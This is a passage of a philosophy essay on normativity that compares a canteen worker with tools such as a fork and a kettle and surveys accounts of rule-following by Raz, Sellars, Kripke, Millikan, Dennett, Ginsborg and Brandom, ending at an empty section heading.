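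Hardimon's test would presumably exclude the torturer's assistant, but to apply it we have to ask what roles people ought to have, which no job description can settle. Still, having doubts on Tuesday morning about staying in catering doesn't excuse the worker from that day's lunch. Owens makes a similar point about people who are free to resign at any time. If someone takes a job and resigns as soon as she dislikes an instruction, her employer will understandably feel misled.

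### What an order adds

A job description leaves much of an employee's day open, and the manager fills it in by giving orders. Owens defines commanding someone as communicating the intention to put her under a new obligation by that very act. A protection racketeer doesn't do this, because he makes it wise to pay without trying to convince anyone that they have an obligation to.

Not everyone who works for someone else has to take orders in this sense. Builders must do what they agreed to, but if the contract leaves something open, they can refuse a later instruction about it without breaking the contract. Owens thinks this is partly why many people prefer to be self-employed, even when a contract specifies their work in great detail. Taylor's phrase "service worker" covers both sorts of people. It also covers the canteen worker's dealings with the diners, who can ask her for soup but can't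 tell her to work on Saturday.

In an influential account, *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argues that an order is both a reason to do something and a reason not to act on certain other reasons. His example is Jeremy, a soldier whose commander orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives him good arguments for disobeying. Jeremy admits that his friend may be right, but thinks it isn't for him to act on his own view. He would still refuse an order to commit an atrocity, so an order doesn't exclude every other reason.

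Suppose the canteen worker would rather serve lunch at half past twelve, because the bread would be fresher, the queue would be shorter, and she could finish her coffee. We can give the order to serve at noon a weight of 5 and each of her reasons a weight of 2. If she adds up the weights, her reasons outweigh the order by 6 to 5. On Raz's account, the order excludes her three reasons, so she should serve at noon even if she thinks of ten more like them. A fire in the kitchen is a different sort of reason, which the order doesn't exclude.

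Raz argues that it can be rational to set aside good reasons, because people can sometimes act better on the reasons they have by following an authority than by judging each case for themselves. If forty people have arranged their breaks around a noon lunch, the worker will probably serve them better by keeping to noon than by choosing the best time each day. She can still think about the excluded reasons, so long as she doesn't act on them. The cracked fork can't obey an order in this sense, because it has no reasons to set aside.

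In one respect, though, orders do make an employee more like a tool, since the person who uses a tool has to justify what is done with it. Owens argues that when an employer gives a binding order, the employer becomes responsible for justifying the act. He imagines an employee whose boss tells her to dismiss someone who may not deserve it. The boss has to answer for the dismissal, though the employee still has to answer for how tactfully she breaks the news.

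But not every order binds an employee. Owens gives the example of a boss who tells an employee to drive the company van at twice the speed limit. She has no obligation to obey, and if she does, she is responsible for speeding. So even an employee who hopes to leave all the responsibility to her boss first has to judge for herself which orders bind her, and she is responsible for any mistake in that judgment.

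### Four days in the canteen

On Monday, the canteen worker serves lunch at noon as usual. On Tuesday, she is at home with a stomach bug. On Wednesday, the manager tells her to serve chicken that has gone off, and on Thursday, she is on strike. For each day, the table shows whether she ought to serve lunch (on Wednesday, the chicken) in each sense of "ought". The instrumental column gives one end and a means to it.

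| | Predictive | Functional | Instrumental | Reason-giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: works as usual | yes | yes | to be ready, turn the ovens on by eleven | yes |
| Tuesday: ill | no, for anyone who knows | yes, of the post | to get a stand-in, ring the manager early | no |
| Wednesday: spoiled chicken | only if she usually gives in | depends on what the post is for | to avoid a row, serve it | no |
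| Thursday: on strike | no | yes, of the post | to win, stay out | disputed |

On Monday, the manager could think of her as a reliable appliance and not go wrong about anything that happens at the counter.

When the canteen worker is ill, what the post requires differs from what she is obliged to do. The post still exists to serve lunch at noon, so whoever fills it ought, in the functional sense, to serve lunch then, just as the cracked fork ought to hold beef. But she has no obligation to do what she can't do. Even if she could get to work, she would have a strong reason not to handle the salad, because she is infectious. One could sensibly count staying at home as part of doing the job well, but that concerns how she should fill the post. The post's purpose is still unmet, because the diners have no lunch.

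On Wednesday, the functional ought depends on how we describe her job. Serving bad chicken is a failure if the job exists to feed people, but refusing is a failure if it exists to carry out the manager's instructions. The reason-giving ought doesn't depend on the description, because she has a decisive reason not to poison anyone. In Raz's terms, the order may exclude her opinions about the menu, but it doesn't exclude the diners' safety. If the manager had merely chosen a dull stew over a good curry, she would have had to serve the stew, and the diners could have complained to him. If she has always given in before, a colleague may say she ought to be dishing up the chicken by now, but that is a prediction and wouldn't excuse her.

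The strike works because the functional ought still holds. An empty counter pressures the manager only if there ought to be lunch on it. It is harder to say whether the employee has most reason to stay out. Her contract gives her a reason to work, while fair pay and a promise to her colleagues may give her reasons not to. Many countries protect the right to strike, so she may not be breaking the contract. We can't decide between these reasons by asking what the post is for.

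If the strikers win, lunch may move to half past twelve, and the worker will have helped change the standard for her post. This is an example of the redesign from within that Kroes and colleagues describe. A fork can fail to hold food, but it can't go on strike or negotiate over what counts as failing.

### Feeling let down

People also react differently when a person fails them than when a tool does. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on him. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier says that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down or betrayed their trust.

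On Baier's view, when we trust someone, we rely on their good will. The manager trusts the canteen worker if he leaves her the keys and counts on her not to take advantage. Someone across the street who knows it is eleven o'clock by the smell of her onions relies on her without trusting her. He has no complaint if she cooks something else.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson explains why good will matters so much. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but normally I would resent him only for the contempt. Resentment is a response to the attitude a person's action shows towards us, which is why an excuse can remove it. On Tuesday, the diners miss lunch just as they would if the worker had stayed in bed out of spite, but once they hear about her stomach bug, they have nothing to resent. Her illness excuses her in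 a way that the crack doesn't excuse the fork, because the crack is what is wrong with the fork.

Strawson also describes an "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take it towards people we can't reason with, but we can also take it for a while towards anyone, for instance as a matter of policy. A manager who draws up the rota by moving names around a grid is doing something like this. The method may work well, but the people on the rota can still have reasons to object.

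C. Thi Nguyen thinks Baier's contrast leaves out our trust in objects. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning it. Climbers trust their ropes this way, and most of us trust the ground until there is an earthquake. When such things fail, people can feel betrayed as well as disappointed. Nguyen suggests this is because we have made them part of how we function, so their failure resembles a failure of our own memory or hands.

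This helps Taylor, because it shows that a user's expectation of a tool can be much more than a forecast. But Nguyen explains the climber's feeling of betrayal by the rope's place in her life, which doesn't require the rope to owe her anything. She can examine the rope, throw it away or write to the manufacturer. The manager can also ask the worker why there was no lunch, and the worker can apologise or tell him that he forgot to order any food. Feeling betrayed is therefore weak evidence that the thing that failed had an obligation. Experiments on blame and cause must likewise allow for people blaming something, or calling it the cause, when it had no obligation.

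Some AI systems may be harder to classify as either tools or employees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, List argues that an AI system could be a genuine agent if treating it as one is the best way to interpret its behaviour, and that some such systems might eventually qualify as moral agents. Even if he is right, it remains open whether they could be morally responsible and whether it would make sense to resent them.

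### The "ought" they share

Taylor's comparison is right that the fork and the employee can both fall short of a functional ought. We can also make predictions about both, as we can about trains and the weather. Both can be means in someone else's plan, but only the employee has ends of her own, so only she can be under an instrumental ought about how to reach them. She is also the only one who can be under a reason-giving ought, because a fork can't have a reason to act. Taylor relies on this difference when she mentions commands, since a command is an attempt to give someone an obligation.

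Even the functional "ought" applies to the fork because of what the fork is, but to the worker only while she holds the job. The cracked fork still ought to hold food after the canteen has thrown it away. If the worker resigns on Friday, someone ought to serve lunch on Monday, but it needn't be her.

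## Meeting a norm without being aware of it

The canteen worker knows what her job requires. One reader of Taylor's essay thought that the kettle behind her counter could also follow a norm, even though it isn't aware of anything. Other readers brought up a cat, which uses its eyes without thinking about what they are for, and a computer program that proves theorems of arithmetic from a short list of axioms.

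All three conform to a norm most of the time. The kettle switches off, the cat walks round the chair, and the program prints only statements that follow from the axioms. It is harder to say whether they *follow* a norm, which requires that they behave as they do because of it.

In a typical electric kettle, steam from the boiling water heats a small disc made of two metals that expand at different rates. The disc bends until it snaps over and opens the switch. A physicist could explain every step without mentioning what kettles ought to do. But somebody put the disc there so that the kettle would stop at boiling point, while nobody designed the cat's eyes. The program differs from both because a programmer can read the rules of proof in its code.

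Taylor asked how anyone could know that cats have no beliefs about what they ought to do. She said their oughts would differ from ours, but so do their beliefs about what is the case. This is a fair question about cats, but it gives no reason to think a kettle has such beliefs. And if following a norm always required a belief about that norm, it would be hard to see how anyone learned to follow their first one.

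### Learning a first language

Sellars (1954) works through this difficulty for language in *Some Reflections on Language Games*. Suppose that learning a language is learning to obey its rules, and that a child is learning to call red things "red". To obey the rule, she has to understand it. The rule is a sentence about the word "red", so she needs a second language in which she can talk about words. That language has its own rules, which she can obey only if she understands a third, and so on without end, so she could never begin.

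The quickest way to stop the regress is to require only that she conform to the rule, which means saying "red" in the right circumstances, however she comes to do it. This seems too weak, because someone who pushes chess pieces about at random and happens to make only legal moves isn't playing chess. In the earlier essay *Language, Rules and Behavior*, Sellars describes training an animal to sit up when he snaps his fingers. The animal's behaviour conforms to the generalization that it sits up at a snap, but he would hardly say that it acts on a rule to do so.

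Sellars also has an imaginary philosopher called Metaphysicus offer a cleverer answer, that the child might be aware of the rule itself before she has any words for it. Sellars replies that being aware of a demand is already a move in the game of reasoning, where one can be correct or mistaken. The child would have to learn that game first, so the regress starts again.

Sellars's own solution is that behaviour can fit a pattern in a third way, neither by luck nor because anyone intends it to. A bee returning from a clover field turns and wiggles in a complicated dance without having the dance in mind. At some point a few bees had nervous systems that produced the dance, this helped them survive, and heredity spread the same wiring to all bees. So each wiggle now happens because of its place in the dance. Sellars calls such behaviour "pattern governed".

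Training can lead a child to meet a norm she is unaware of, as natural selection did with the bees. In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars describes parents who know the rules of the language. They think that their child ought to say "red" when she sees red things, and conclude that they ought to bring this about, so they encourage some of her noises and correct others. At first she conforms to the rule without grasping it, but the rule still helps explain what she says because her parents had it in mind. Later she learns to talk about words as well as things, and can then criticise other people's usage and her own.

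Nobody rewards a kettle for switching off, but the explanation takes the same form. Its designers thought that kettles ought to stop at boiling point, concluded that they themselves ought to fit a switch that responds to steam, and fitted one. As with Sellars's clock chimes, the only "ought" that anyone obeys is the one for people, so on this account the kettle's norm lies in its makers' thinking. An old kettle with no switch might also stop at the right moment if a fuse happened to blow just as the water boiled, but only by luck, because nobody's view about kettles played any part in it.

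The theorem prover's programmers likewise hold the norm for it, even though the program also contains the rules. The cat is a harder case for Sellars. Evolution explains why cats steer by sight, much as it explains the bees' dance, but this account no longer includes anyone who thinks that cats ought to see. It doesn't yet explain why a cat that walks into a chair has got something wrong, rather than just done something cats seldom do.

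The story about the child also has a gap. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the nature of the rule-governed moves on which his theory of meaning depends. One could accept everything Sellars says about training and still wonder what turns a reliable noise into a statement that something is red.

### Mistakes, and a machine that nearly adds

It would be simpler to say that the norm for a thing is whatever the thing is disposed to do. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument against this. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which Kripke defines like this:

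x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past answers fit both rules. If you meant quus, you should now say 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the right answer.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, sets out Kripke's two main objections to the reply that you were always disposed to say 125. First, some numbers are too big for anybody to add, so you have no disposition to give their sum, even though they have one. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If the rule you meant were the one that fits your dispositions, your mistakes would follow that rule and so wouldn't be mistakes. Appealing to your disposition to correct yourself doesn't help, because people who add up long columns of figures sometimes "correct" a right answer to a wrong one. Hannah Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity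 and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) puts most weight on a third objection, that the fact that you *would* say 125 doesn't make it true that you *ought* to.

The objection about mistakes applies to kettles too. If someone leaves the lid open, the steam escapes, the disc stays cool and the water goes on boiling. The kettle's dispositions exactly fit the rule "switch off at boiling point if the lid is shut, and otherwise carry on". A kettle with a jammed switch fits the rule "boil dry". If we infer a kettle's norm from its dispositions, every kettle meets its norm, even a broken one.

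A version of this problem came up under Taylor's essay. One reader had said that the theorem prover makes claims about what is so without relying on any "ought". Taylor answered that treating the program as making claims means interpreting it by a standard, so we can conceive of its being broken. Another reader thought the program did follow norms, namely the norms of reasoning that somebody programmed into it. A program that prints grammatical but random statements follows no such norms, this reader said, and so isn't a theorem prover. The reader added that people's ability to follow norms is also at least partly "programmed" from outside.

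A third participant tried to do without norms by arguing that some systems don't do arithmetic under any interpretation. The participant used "interpretation" to mean a homomorphism, which is a translation that preserves structure. For example, a box might have three coloured keys and three lamps in the same colours, and light one lamp when someone presses two keys in turn. Pressing red then green lights the red lamp, but pressing green then red lights the green lamp. We can't read the colours as 0, 1 and 2 and the box as adding them, going back to 0 after 2, because addition gives the same answer in either order. As long as different colours stand for different numbers, no translation makes this box an adder. The participant concluded that whether a system does arithmetic is a matter of fact that involves no "ought".

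Taylor granted that whether one fixed procedure implements another is a matter of fact. But she claimed that a mathematician has to follow some norms to be justified in believing that a program does arithmetic. She also claimed that calling the program's output a "map" of the numbers means saying what it is supposed to do, which the algorithm alone doesn't settle.

Her first claim seems right, but it concerns the mathematician. In a paper on Sellars in *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity* (Achourioti, Andrade and Staudacher, 2009), Jim O'Shea distinguishes describing something from the thing described. Anyone who uses the concept of a stone is subject to norms for using it, but stones "know no ought's", and the same could be true of theorem provers.

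The commenter's test needs some limits. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that if we can match physical states to computational ones however we like, then any ordinary object, even a rock, implements any finite automaton, a simple abstract machine. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states from other starting points. That condition rules out the rock, so the commenter can say that whether something does arithmetic isn't just a matter of interpretation.

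Even so, the test can't distinguish a faulty adder from something that isn't an adder. Suppose the makers of the coloured box meant it to add, but it gives wrong answers because someone crossed two wires. By the test, it still isn't an adder. Taylor too said that "this computer implements PA" (the axioms of arithmetic) is false if a bug makes the computer print something that isn't a theorem. By that standard, a buggy prover doesn't count as a prover of arithmetic, even a bad one, just as Vaesen's adding machine seemed to stop being an adder when it gave the wrong sum. To call the program buggy, we need to know what it is for.

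Kripke says much the same about machines. When wires melt or gears slip, whether this is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, since another designer might have wanted a machine whose wires melt. That may be a satisfactory answer for calculators and kettles. But the sceptic asked about what people mean, and people have no designer, so it can't be the whole answer for them.

### Norms that belong to an interpretation

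The reader with the kettle said that we can interpret a system as following norms from a "stance", which is Dennett's term. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three stances from which we can predict what something will do. We took the design stance when we assumed that the adding machine would work as designed. From the physical stance, we predict a thing's behavior from its materials and the laws of nature. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and assume that it will do what is sensible given them. Few people who play against a chess computer could predict its next move from its circuits, but they can often do so by assuming that it wants to win.

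On this view, a thing is subject to a norm if interpreting it in terms of that norm is useful. The design stance works very well for predicting a kettle, and it also works for the theorem prover. The intentional stance works well for the cat, which will probably go round the chair because it sees the chair and wants its dinner. Taylor makes a similar point. On the best interpretation she knows of that gives cats minds, they wouldn't steer by sight unless they believed their eyes were informing them. She adds that interpreting rocks this way "is not illuminating", and Dennett would agree, because we can already predict what a rock will do from the physical stance.

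It is less clear what happens to the norm when a prediction fails. Once the kettle's switch has jammed, the design stance no longer helps predict what the kettle will do, but people still say that it ought to switch off. If the norm existed only because the design stance was useful for prediction, the norm should disappear when the stance stops being useful.

For Dennett, whether a device makes a mistake depends on what it is for. He imagines a drinks machine built in the United States with a device that accepts American quarters. The device responds the same way to quarter-balboas, a Panamanian coin. If someone in New York puts in a quarter-balboa, the machine accepts it by mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, to a new owner who chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas. The device works exactly as it did before, but now accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting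 an American quarter is a mistake.

So two machines can have the same dispositions and make different mistakes. Dennett thinks there is no fact about what the device "really" detects beyond such facts about its use and history, and he thinks the same is true of human minds. Many philosophers find this much easier to accept for drinks machines than for human minds. For the kettle, his account is close to Sellars's, except that the norm can come from the people who choose and use the kettle as well as from the people who made it.

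### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan wants to answer Kripke's sceptic without relying on a designer or an interpreter. She begins with the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after any passing female. It turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line that will cross her path, because if it flew towards her, she would be gone by the time it arrived.

The geometry is simple enough for a fly because females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, and the male always accelerates at much the same rate. The male needs to turn by the angle of her image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, that gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees away from her.

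The hoverfly very probably doesn't have this formula anywhere in its head. But Millikan argues that following it is one of the hoverfly's biological purposes, since hoverflies have the mechanism today because ancestors that turned this way caught females.

Kripke's sceptic could propose a different rule here as well. Suppose no male had ever seen an image move clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then all past successes also fit the "quoverfly" rule, which is to do nothing at those speeds and otherwise to turn according to the formula. Millikan replies that the exception plays no part in explaining why the ancestors succeeded. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, and the fact that it is also red is no part of the explanation. She then supposes that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot at those speeds, so that their dispositions really do fit the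 quoverfly rule. Their purpose, she argues, is still to follow the simpler rule, because failing to react at those speeds never helped a hoverfly to breed.

So this account leaves room for mistakes. A crippled hoverfly has no disposition to make the turn, but making it is still its purpose. A hoverfly that the wind blows round to the correct angle matches the rule only by chance, like the kettle with the lucky fuse.

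Millikan also separates the rule about images from the rule that it serves, which is to catch females. A male that chases a distant bird has turned exactly as the formula requires, but it isn't doing what the turn is for. Similarly, the kettle's switch is meant to open when steam heats the disc. If the lid is open and no steam heats the disc, the switch is working perfectly when it stays closed, but the kettle doesn't stop at boiling point. A cat's eyes may also be working properly when it walks into a very clean glass door.

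If we extend Millikan's account to things that people design and copy, all three examples have purposes that they can fail to achieve. This is true even though no theorem prover will ever print all of the infinitely many theorems of arithmetic, because a purpose doesn't require a good record of success. Millikan points out that very few sperm ever reach an ovum.

Animals that learn can acquire new purposes. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid anything that tastes the same. If it eats soap and gets sick, it acquires the purpose of not eating soap, even if no rat has ever had that purpose before. Millikan thinks people come to mean addition by "plus" in a broadly similar way, through general learning abilities that evolved for other reasons.

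The sceptic might not accept this. Millikan admits that she assumes an objective difference between a simple rule and one with an arbitrary exception, and Kripke's puzzle gets much of its force from doubts about what makes one rule simpler than another. Also, a biological purpose can make an action a mistake without giving the animal a reason to avoid it. If the rat happened to catch an infection after eating corn, it would acquire the purpose of avoiding corn, and would keep it even if there were nothing else to eat. In the functional sense, the rat ought not to eat corn, even though it will starve if it doesn't.

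### A child counting by twos

Ginsborg thinks that a theory of purposes or dispositions, however refined, misses something about people. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by hearing others do it. After 40, the child says "42". She can't say what 40 plus 2 is, and may not understand the question. But if someone suggests that she should have said "43", she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next.

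A parrot can learn to say "green" whenever it sees something green. Its training determines which sound it makes, but how it applies that sound to new objects depends on its nature. If all the objects in its lessons were green, opaque and inedible, it will still say "green" when it sees a green apple. Ginsborg accepts that we can explain the child's behaviour in the same way. But the child, unlike the parrot, takes "42" to be appropriate given what she has said so far. Ginsborg calls this "primitive" normativity because it doesn't depend on recognising a rule that the answer follows.

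On this account, a child has a sense of getting it right before she has the rule, which neatly stops Sellars's regress. Sorting or counting with that sense helps her learn the rule. An adult who means addition by "plus" is disposed to give the sum and takes the sum to fit her earlier uses of the word.

Unlike the child, the theorem prover has no sense that anything is appropriate, though it contains the rule. Ginsborg allows that the child's brain may also contain a representation of "add two", but says it couldn't justify her confidence in "42" because she has no access to it. So the prover's code wouldn't make it follow a norm in Ginsborg's sense. The kettle doesn't follow one either. The cat's case is unclear. A cat that crouches for a jump, hesitates and climbs down may have felt that something wasn't right, or it may simply have become more afraid than hungry.

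Ginsborg contrasts people with salt. When salt fails to dissolve, we say only that it isn't showing its disposition to dissolve, not that it isn't doing as it ought. She is right about salt, but people do say that a faulty kettle isn't doing as it ought. Her contrast shows that a disposition isn't enough to justify an "ought", but not that a sense of appropriateness is the only thing that could be added to justify one, since the kettle also differs from the salt in having a function.

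*Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) argues that Ginsborg doesn't adequately answer Kripke's point about numbers too large to add, and that she is wrong to deny that a speaker's understanding of a word guides her use of it. The second objection concerns a central claim of Ginsborg's theory, that the child's sense of appropriateness doesn't explain why she says "42", because her natural dispositions already do. If so, we may wonder whether the child says it *because of* any norm, or says it for the parrot's reasons and then feels that it is appropriate. A child who naturally goes on with "43" would also presumably feel just as sure, so the feeling can't by itself be what makes "42" right.

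### Treating something as a mistake

Other philosophers think following a norm involves an attitude that people show in how they treat one another. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared habits with rules. A group may regularly go to the cinema on Saturday nights, and its men may regularly take off their hats in church. Nobody minds if someone stays at home on Saturday, but others criticise a man who keeps his hat on in church, and they think the criticism is justified. Hart calls this attitude the internal aspect of rules. An observer who ignored it could learn to predict that drivers stop at red lights. But he would treat the light as a sign that they will stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain, and miss that drivers treat it as a reason to stop.

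Kettles have only habits in Hart's sense, because they don't criticise failures. The people who use them do criticise a kettle for boiling dry, so people have a rule about kettles. But Hart was explaining what it is for a group to have a rule, and he didn't think every member had to accept the rule as a standard. In a legal system, many people may obey the law from fear or routine, as long as the officials accept its rules as standards. So his theory doesn't rule out that something can be subject to a norm without having such an attitude itself.

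In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom took as basic the attitude of treating an action as correct or incorrect. He agrees with Sellars that norms can't all be explicit rules, because applying each rule correctly would require another rule. He also agrees with Kripke that regularities can't replace rules, because any finite run of behaviour fits countless rules. Norms must therefore first be implicit in what people do when they treat actions as correct or incorrect. In one of his examples, a community requires anyone who enters a certain hut to show a leaf from the right kind of tree. The members need not be able to state the rule, and may enforce it just by beating anyone who enters without a leaf.

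One might object that a disposition to beat people fits many rules too. Perhaps the villagers beat everyone without a leaf except on days with more than 57 visitors. Brandom answers that beating someone can itself be incorrect, and that the penalty may be purely normative, such as losing the right to attend a festival. He avoids reducing norms to dispositions only by explaining one norm in terms of others. He accepts this, but his critics think it makes little progress on Kripke's question.

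The theorem prover is a test for Brandom's view because some programs check proofs as well as producing them. A checker rejects any step that breaks the rules, which looks rather like treating the step as a mistake. But rejection alone is not enough, since a turnstile also rejects people without tickets. For Brandom, the checker would have to be answerable for its own verdicts, in a practice where others can challenge them and it can defend or withdraw them. With a simple checker, the mathematicians do all of that on its behalf. A cat that hisses at a kitten might be a little closer to treating something as a mistake, though it is hard to say what rule would apply to the kitten.

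The accounts give these answers when we ask whether each thing follows its norm:

| | Kettle | Cat | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellars | no, but its makers did | no, but evolution explains the pattern | no, but its programmers did |
| Dennett | yes, if that interpretation is useful | yes, likewise | yes, likewise |
| Millikan | yes, without representing it | yes, without representing it | yes, and the rule is in its code |
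| Ginsborg | no | perhaps | no |
| Hart and Brandom | no, its users have the norm | probably not | no, mathematicians have the norm |

Part of this disagreement is about the word "follow". Everyone in the table can accept that the kettle's switch is there because of what people want from kettles, and that a kettle with a jammed switch is faulty. The reader who said that a kettle ought to switch itself off was right about that, and the claim doesn't depend on the kettle being aware of anything. Saying that the kettle follows the norm is more misleading, because it suggests that the kettle does something more than work properly.

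The accounts disagree about the cat in substance, not just in wording. Those of Sellars, Hart and Brandom require people to hold the norm, but cats could see well or badly long before there were any people. Millikan's theory explains this best, though a drawback is that it counts the hoverfly as a follower of rules. It also suits the functional "ought", because it allows for failure that nobody notices.

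A person can do more than work properly. The reader who said that other people partly program our ability to follow norms was probably right about how it starts. The child in Sellars's story says "red" because her parents trained her to. But a few years later she can tell her parents that they are using a word wrongly, and they may have to admit that she is right.

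## The argument from using oneself as a tool

A person can ask whether she is working properly and, if she decides she isn't, stop trusting her own conclusions. Taylor's main argument in "Is Requires Ought" is about people who can do this. Taylor mentions the fork only as a comparison, to explain what it means to hold a tool to a standard, and then treats the tool's user as a tool too.

Suppose a mathematician has spent the afternoon checking a proof and now believes that it is valid. Here is a reconstruction of Taylor's argument, applied to her:

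1. She believes that the proof is valid, and her justification is that she has checked it.
2. This is a good justification only if she did the job of checking satisfactorily.
3. So if she relies on it, she expects herself to do that job satisfactorily.
4. A reasonable person who expects herself to do a job satisfactorily accepts that she ought to do it satisfactorily.
5. So she must either accept that she ought to check satisfactorily or stop believing, on the strength of her checking, that the proof is valid.

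Taylor uses the fork to support premise 4, which she calls "somewhat subtle". A diner can hold a fork to a standard even though a fork can't agree to anything, and a manager can hold a worker to a standard that the worker rejects. But when the mathematician uses herself as a tool, she both applies the standard and has to meet it. If she relied on her checking while denying that she ought to check properly, she would be disagreeing with herself.

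This is a good reason to treat the mathematician differently from the fork, but the word "expect" is still a problem. After a glass of wine, she expects her liver to break down the alcohol. She relies on this function, but any "ought" she accepts here applies to her liver and requires nothing of her. Premise 4 seems true only of functions that people perform by doing something, so we need to know whether forming a belief is always something a person does.

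### From a belief to a set-point

In the comments, Taylor attempted a more formal proof with six axioms. It concerns a reflective, reasonable agent, and we can again use the mathematician. In plain words, the axioms are:

1. She believes that the proof is valid, and she believes that she believes it.
2. She believes that if she believes it, then some system that works well caused her to, and she is an essential part of that system.
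3. She believes that when such a system works well, she does her own part in it well.
4. If she believes that she does her part well, she believes that she is trying to.
5. She believes that if she is trying to do her part well, she has a set-point of doing it well.
6. If she believes that she has this set-point, she does have it.

The system might include the mathematician's eyes, her notes and a textbook as well as her reasoning. Taylor concludes that the mathematician has at least one set-point, a value she acts to maintain. This conclusion doesn't yet involve "ought", so Taylor adds the premise that if a reasonable agent has a set-point for something she controls, she believes it ought to happen.

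The argument has a small logical gap. The first two axioms show only that the mathematician believes in some system or other, while axioms 4 and 6 concern a particular system that she has beliefs about. Someone can believe that a colleague took her sandwich without suspecting any particular colleague. The gap is easy to close here because the mathematician has a particular process in mind, her own work that afternoon.

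Axiom 6 is harder to defend. An agent who believes she has a set-point that she lacks might only be mistaken, not incoherent as Taylor says. A referee can sincerely believe that she is trying to find errors in a friend's proof when she is looking for an excuse to pass it. But Taylor may not need this axiom. Without it, the mathematician still believes that she has the set-point, so she can hardly reject the "ought" that she thinks comes with it.

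### A source that always agrees

Taylor defends axiom 2 as a requirement of coherence, since a belief doesn't fit well with the further belief that it came from an unreliable source. She illustrates this with probabilities. Let X be some claim and R the event that a source reports X. Suppose that X is as likely as not before the report, and that the source reports X whether or not it is true:

P(X) = 0.5, P(R | X) = 1, P(R | not X) = 1

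By Bayes' rule, the probability of X after the report is

P(X | R) = (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

So nobody can consistently accept these three figures and also become certain of X on hearing the report. If half the proofs that reach a referee are valid and she passes all of them, half of the proofs she passes are valid. If she passes every valid proof but only one in ten invalid ones, that share rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91. It reaches 1 only if she never passes an invalid proof.

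The calculation is correct, but one reader objected that it applies only to someone who has an opinion about the source. Most animals have no concept of reflection, and most people have mostly accurate beliefs without ever asking what produced them. Someone who assigns a probability to X but has no view about R can't have a conflict between the two.

In the essay's example, Taylor believes there is a plate on a desk because she believes her visual system works well. Another reader replied that people don't need to know anything about the visual cortex to believe in a plate, and that they believed things perfectly well two hundred years ago. Taylor answered that this reader does think his visual cortex produces what he sees, and that if he also thought it was inaccurate, he should reconsider his belief in the plate.

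That is true, but axiom 2 requires more. The calculation and the plate both show that we shouldn't believe something while thinking its source is unreliable. Axiom 2 requires us to think the source *is* reliable, and someone who has never considered the matter doesn't think it is reliable or unreliable. This requirement is reasonable for the mathematician, since her only reason to believe the proof is valid is that she checked it.

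Mathematical logic gives some reason to be wary of demanding self-endorsement. In a discussion of a later essay by Taylor, a reader pointed out that a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The reader suspected that in philosophy, too, we should prefer theories that don't try to justify themselves. Taylor replied that a consistent theory can still prove something more modest. For instance, it can prove, in a proof of length n, that no contradiction has a proof shorter than about n². The reader answered that every inconsistent theory has short proofs of this kind too, so finding one is, if anything, slight evidence of inconsistency. The mathematician's confidence in her own checking has a similar weakness, because a careless checker might be just as confident.

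### Trying to get it right

The reader who objected to the probability example thought axioms 4 and 5 were the most likely to fail. To support axiom 4, the step from working well to trying, Taylor says working well is a narrow target that nobody hits by accident. She adds that accidental success wouldn't justify a belief anyway. But a thing can work well without either luck or effort. Millikan's hoverfly turns through the correct angle because the same turn helped its ancestors breed. Human eyes work well for a similar reason, and someone who glances at her desk and sees a plate has good grounds for believing it's there, though she wasn't trying to do anything.

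Checking a proof is different. Taylor says that nobody can justifiably believe that they have checked one without trying to do certain things, such as interpreting the notation correctly. Smith's (2018) account of thinking in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge* supports Taylor. He imagines us in an armchair, wondering, as René Descartes did, whether we can know anything. We intentionally focus our attention on the question because we want the answer. A loud bang can also make us focus our attention, but we don't do that intentionally.

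So people can get some knowledge only by trying to get it, and Taylor's argument works best for knowledge of that kind. But her thesis is that every "is" claim relies on an "ought". To cover the case of seeing the plate, Taylor could say that once someone asks whether she can trust her eyes, she has begun to check them, and checking involves trying. That is plausible, but it makes the "ought" depend on the person asking the question, and she could have seen the plate without asking it.

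According to Axiom 5, trying involves having a set-point, and Taylor defends this by saying that the two are the same thing. If that is a definition, the axiom holds, but we learn nothing new about the mathematician from it. If it means that people who try to do something always compare how things are with a target and correct the difference, it is a claim about how minds work and needs evidence. Taylor lists some set-points involved in reading a theorem, such as applying a statement about all numbers to each number and remembering what the theorem means. These are good examples of what a reader has to achieve, but they don't show how the brain achieves it.

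### From a set-point to an "ought"

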